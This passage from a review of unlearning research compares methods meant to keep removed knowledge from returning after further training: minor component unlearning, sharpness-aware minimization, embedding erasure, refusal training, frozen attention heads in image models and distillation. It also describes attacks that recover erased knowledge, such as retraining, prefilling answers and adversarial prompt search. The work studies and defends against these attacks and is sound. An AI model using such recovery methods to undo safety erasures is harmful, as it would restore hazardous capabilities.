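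According to this formula, further training can reverse changes to minor components, but only slowly. A second argument is that minor components carry details specific to each example, and retraining on merely related text never rebuilds them because the gradients from different examples cancel. That protection would not apply if the later data contained the forgotten facts themselves.

The method, *minor component unlearning* (MCU), subtracts the average direction and the leading components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. In the main tests, it removes 8 or 32 directions in total. Changes along those directions then can't lower the loss, so training has to lower it through the minor components.

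The researchers added MCU to RMU and to *MLP Breaking*, which pushes feed-forward outputs towards right angles with their original values. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the gradients before each update.

To test relearning, they made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80 percent of them, and measured its accuracy on the other 20 percent. The two parts share as little information as possible, so a model that had never learned the held-out facts should stay near 25 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing. The table shows the highest smoothed accuracy during up to 100 passes of retraining. SAM is an alternative to MCU, described below.

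| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no retraining) | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| RMU, MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% |
| RMU, CIR | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| RMU, CIR, MCU | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking, MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% |

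MCU alone lowered the recovered accuracy by only 1 to 4 points. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking gave the largest single improvement, and adding MCU then lowered recovered accuracy by another 3 to 6 points. That combination left general knowledge almost intact, with the cybersecurity model scoring 64.7 percent on a standard test, down from 65.1.

The biology figures are imprecise because the held-out fifth of the 144 questions has only about 29, so one question is worth about three points. Two checks make the effect of MCU more credible. When Xiao and colleagues compared checkpoints that had forgotten the same amount before retraining, MCU still lowered the recovered accuracy, from 38.9 to 32.6 percent on cybersecurity and from 29.6 to 25.4 percent on biology. When they removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity model recovered to 37.6 percent, about the same as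 without MCU.

They also tried retraining the model to reproduce the original model's internal activations, which they describe as a strictly stronger attack. On cybersecurity, it raised the best combination to only 28.7 percent, less than ordinary retraining did, so it was evidently not the stronger attack there.

### Looking for a flat minimum

*Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) aims for weights where the loss stays low even if someone shifts them slightly. For unlearning, this means that the model should still seem ignorant after a small change in any direction. The objective is

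minimize over θ: the maximum of L(θ + e) for all shifts *e* of length at most ρ

where θ is the weights, *L* is the unlearning loss and ρ is a small fixed distance. In practice, each step uses one gradient to find the worst nearby shift and a second gradient, computed at the shifted weights, for the actual update. This roughly doubles the cost of unlearning.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM gives limited and inconsistent benefits, but their results are more favourable. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity and worse on biology. Without CIR, it held the recovered biology accuracy to 48.5 percent, compared with 57.5 for MCU, although it lowered general knowledge by about three more points.

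At least one of the SAM results is doubtful. All five scores reported for MLP Breaking with SAM on cybersecurity match those on a dataset about the dates of historical events, which suggests a copying error.

### Erasing a concept from the token embeddings

Most unlearning methods change the feed-forward blocks. But some knowledge about a word is present in its *embedding*, the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before any other processing. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that this leftover knowledge makes relearning easier.

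Their method, EMBER, collects the embeddings of tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated sentences. It approximates each embedding as a sum of shared directions, and allows each direction to contribute to only 1 percent of the tokens. A direction shared by "Hogwarts" and "wand", for example, might represent Harry Potter. EMBER keeps the directions that contribute mainly to tokens found only in the concept's sentences, and a language model checks that those tokens fit the concept. The edit is then

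new embedding = old embedding − δ · (contribution of the concept's directions)

Setting δ = 1 subtracts the estimated contribution exactly, but larger values often worked better. EMBER changes at most 0.14 percent of the vocabulary per concept, or fewer than 200 of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens.

The researchers tested 18 concepts, including World War II and cannabis, with multiple-choice questions. To measure relearning, they fine-tuned each edited model on a small set of paragraphs about the concept. Llama-3.1-8B models edited with earlier methods had 70 to 76 percent accuracy after this fine-tuning. Adding EMBER to RMU or to another method, CRISP, lowered accuracy after relearning by 31 to 33 percent in Llama and 16 to 24 percent in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

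The best result in Llama came from pairing EMBER with a similar edit to the feed-forward weights. Accuracy was 29.1 percent after erasure and 35 percent after relearning, not far above guessing. It is hard to say how much of the remaining rise came from old knowledge without a comparison to a model that never learned the material and was given the same paragraphs.

This combination also damaged neighbouring knowledge. The model correctly answered 56.1 percent of open-ended questions about similar topics, compared with 71.9 percent when Suslik and colleagues edited only the embeddings. SAM did not help in their setting, where the erasure methods update only some of the weights.

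An embedding edit might last unusually well if training resumes on data that leaves the concept out. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, a token's input embedding receives a gradient only when that token appears in the text. Names such as "Hogwarts" would hardly ever appear in such data, so little except weight decay would change their input embeddings. The rest of the model would keep changing, though, and the experiments did not test this kind of training.

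### Training a model to refuse

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, train models to refuse questions about a forgotten topic. Their method, JensUn++, trains the model to respond to these questions with a fixed answer such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." On retain questions, it trains the model to keep the original model's output probabilities. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This divergence has an upper limit, so the loss can't grow indefinitely as it can under gradient ascent.

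A model trained to refuse could still complete the true answer when given its first words. To prevent this, JensUn++ puts the beginning of the true answer before the refusal in half of the training examples, so the model has to switch from answering to refusing. Llama-3.2-3B still revealed 48 percent of the facts about the Challenger disaster without this step, and none with it. The test is strict, because a fact counts as revealed if any rewording of any question about it produces the answer.

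In one experiment, Peleg and colleagues removed four topics from Llama one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Afterward, Llama revealed none of the facts on the first three topics and 12 percent of those on the last. The researchers take this as evidence that forgotten topics do not return during later training. But each later round taught the model to give the same refusal to questions on a new topic, so it was unlikely to undo the earlier refusals and may even have strengthened them.

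In a second experiment, which used ordinary training, the researchers removed all four topics at once and then trained the models for ten passes on the retain questions, some of which concern closely related subjects. The table shows the share of forgotten facts each model revealed before and after this training. JensUn is the method's predecessor.

| Model | Learning rate | JensUn++ | JensUn | NPO |
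|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00001 | 8% → 11% | 8% → 18% | 35% → 51% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.000002 | 0% → 23% | 20% → 45% | 62% → 54% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.000005 | 10% → 12% | 4% → 20% | 43% → 39% |

JensUn++ had the best final result in all three models, which originally revealed 88 to 95 percent of the facts. But after retraining on questions about other things, Ministral went from revealing none of the 100 facts to revealing 23, so its perfect score before retraining poorly predicted how well the unlearning would last.

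The wording of the refusal also mattered. After retraining, the model revealed 16 percent of the 25 Challenger facts if the refusal began with "Unfortunately" and 48 percent if it didn't, up from 0 and 8 percent. If unlearning had removed the facts, one extra word in the refusal should make little difference. More likely, the model still retains many of them and some refusals block them more firmly than others.

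### Image models with some attention heads left unchanged

A text-to-image diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a picture that fits a prompt. People often fine-tune these models on a few photographs to add a new subject, such as their own dog. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that this fine-tuning can bring back a concept the developer had erased, even though the photographs are unrelated to it.

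The SHACE method first fine-tunes the original model on unrelated subjects to find attention heads whose outputs hardly change in direction or size. During erasure, it freezes the weights of the 30 most stable heads, so the erasure has to be stored in the other weights. The reasoning is that later fine-tuning tends to return stable heads to their original behaviour, which would undo any part of the erasure stored in them.

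The main test erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then taught the model to generate a new dog from four photographs, using 200 steps of DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning method. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning for different choices of frozen heads. All three scores measure how often prompts still produce a gun, and UDA and P4D search for prompts that get around the erasure.

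| Heads frozen during erasure | Basic success rate | UDA | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% | 6% → 34% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| 30 random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% | 2% → 8% |
| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% | 0% → 10% |

Freezing some heads clearly helped, but which heads were frozen mattered much less. Freezing random heads, or even the least stable ones, worked about as well as freezing stable ones on two of the three measures. On UDA, both alternatives ended much higher than SHACE, mainly because they had started higher; fine-tuning added 8 and 10 points, compared with 6 for SHACE. Choosing stable heads therefore seems to improve the original erasure more than its persistence, and the proposed explanation for why SHACE lasts is less well supported than its results.

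SHACE still suppressed guns when Li and colleagues extended the fine-tuning to 600 steps, and when they fine-tuned with two methods they had not used to choose the heads. They caution that SHACE is not generally guaranteed to keep an erased concept suppressed if someone trains the model on it again.

They compare SHACE with ResAlign, which prepares for later training by simulating it. Instead of minimizing the harmful behaviour of the current weights θ, such methods minimize

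L(A(θ))

where A(θ) is the weights after a practice round of fine-tuning and *L* measures the unwanted behaviour. The most direct version runs several practice steps for every real update, which multiplies the cost. ResAlign uses a mathematical shortcut that treats the fine-tuned weights as a compromise between fitting the new data and staying close to the starting point.

ResAlign's results depended heavily on the photographs used for further training. It started at 36 percent on UDA. DreamBooth training raised that to 56 percent with pictures of a dog, but lowered it to 22 percent with a person and 24 percent with a vase. Some of this may be chance, but a developer who tested only the vase would have expected the erasure to hold.

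### Why passing one test may not be enough

The displaced-weight example helps explain why results depend on the learning rate. The share of the displacement that remains depends almost entirely on the product of the learning rate, the curvature and the number of steps. If a test leaves 90 percent of an edit in place, training for ten times as many steps or at ten times the learning rate would leave 35 percent, and doing both would leave practically nothing.

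Resumed pretraining can easily go well beyond the conditions in these tests. OLMo 2's peak learning rate is 40 times the rate in the Llama retraining test for JensUn++. SAM has a similar limit because it checks only weight shifts up to a fixed distance, and longer training can move the weights farther than that.

The later training data matters because whether a component is dominant or minor depends on the kind of text. Xiao and colleagues assume the relearning data varies along much the same directions as the forget set. Other data may vary strongly along directions that are minor in the forget set, and training on it would then change the edited activity much faster. The later data can also oppose the edit for reasons unrelated to the topic. For instance, training on retain questions rewards direct answers, which works against a habit of refusing.

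The same dataset can affect models differently. Training undid more of the unlearning in Ministral than in Llama, even though Ministral's learning rate was a fifth of Llama's. A developer would therefore need to test several learning rates and datasets on their own model, and continue each run until the results stop changing.

### Distilling into partly random weights

Lee and colleagues found that their bilingual model relearned Korean quickly because it kept its old weights, and they used that finding to make unlearning last. They first unlearn a topic by an ordinary method, then train a second network to imitate the resulting model, a process called *distillation*. The second network learns the unlearned model's behavior without copying the weights that still hold the hidden knowledge.

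Training a completely fresh network is expensive. Their method, UNDO, therefore starts the second network from a damaged copy of the unlearned model, with its weights partly shrunk and mixed with random noise:

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random weights

Here α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β scales the noise. A larger α removes more of the hidden knowledge and makes the model more resistant to relearning, but it also removes more of the old abilities, so the model needs more repair.

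UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning on small language and arithmetic tasks as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 percent as much compute as training from scratch and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. This is the most direct evidence that a method applied after training can match a model that never learned the material. The best combination with MCU also stayed near chance on held-out biology facts, but that test had about 29 questions and no retrained model for comparison.

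### Filtering the pretraining data

A model trained on filtered data is a never-learned baseline, because it never saw the removed material, apart from whatever the filter missed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering at a much larger scale than the Wikipedia experiments on selective gradient masking. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data.

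The filtered models substantially resisted deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about such threats, more than ten times what existing methods applied after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

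Filtering takes little extra compute only if the developer decides on it before training. If the developer finds a problem halfway through a run, starting again with filtered data means repeating half a run of training. If UNDO's savings carried over to large models, distillation at that point would take 30 to 40 percent of the compute of a full run. In either case, the remaining data would also need filtering.
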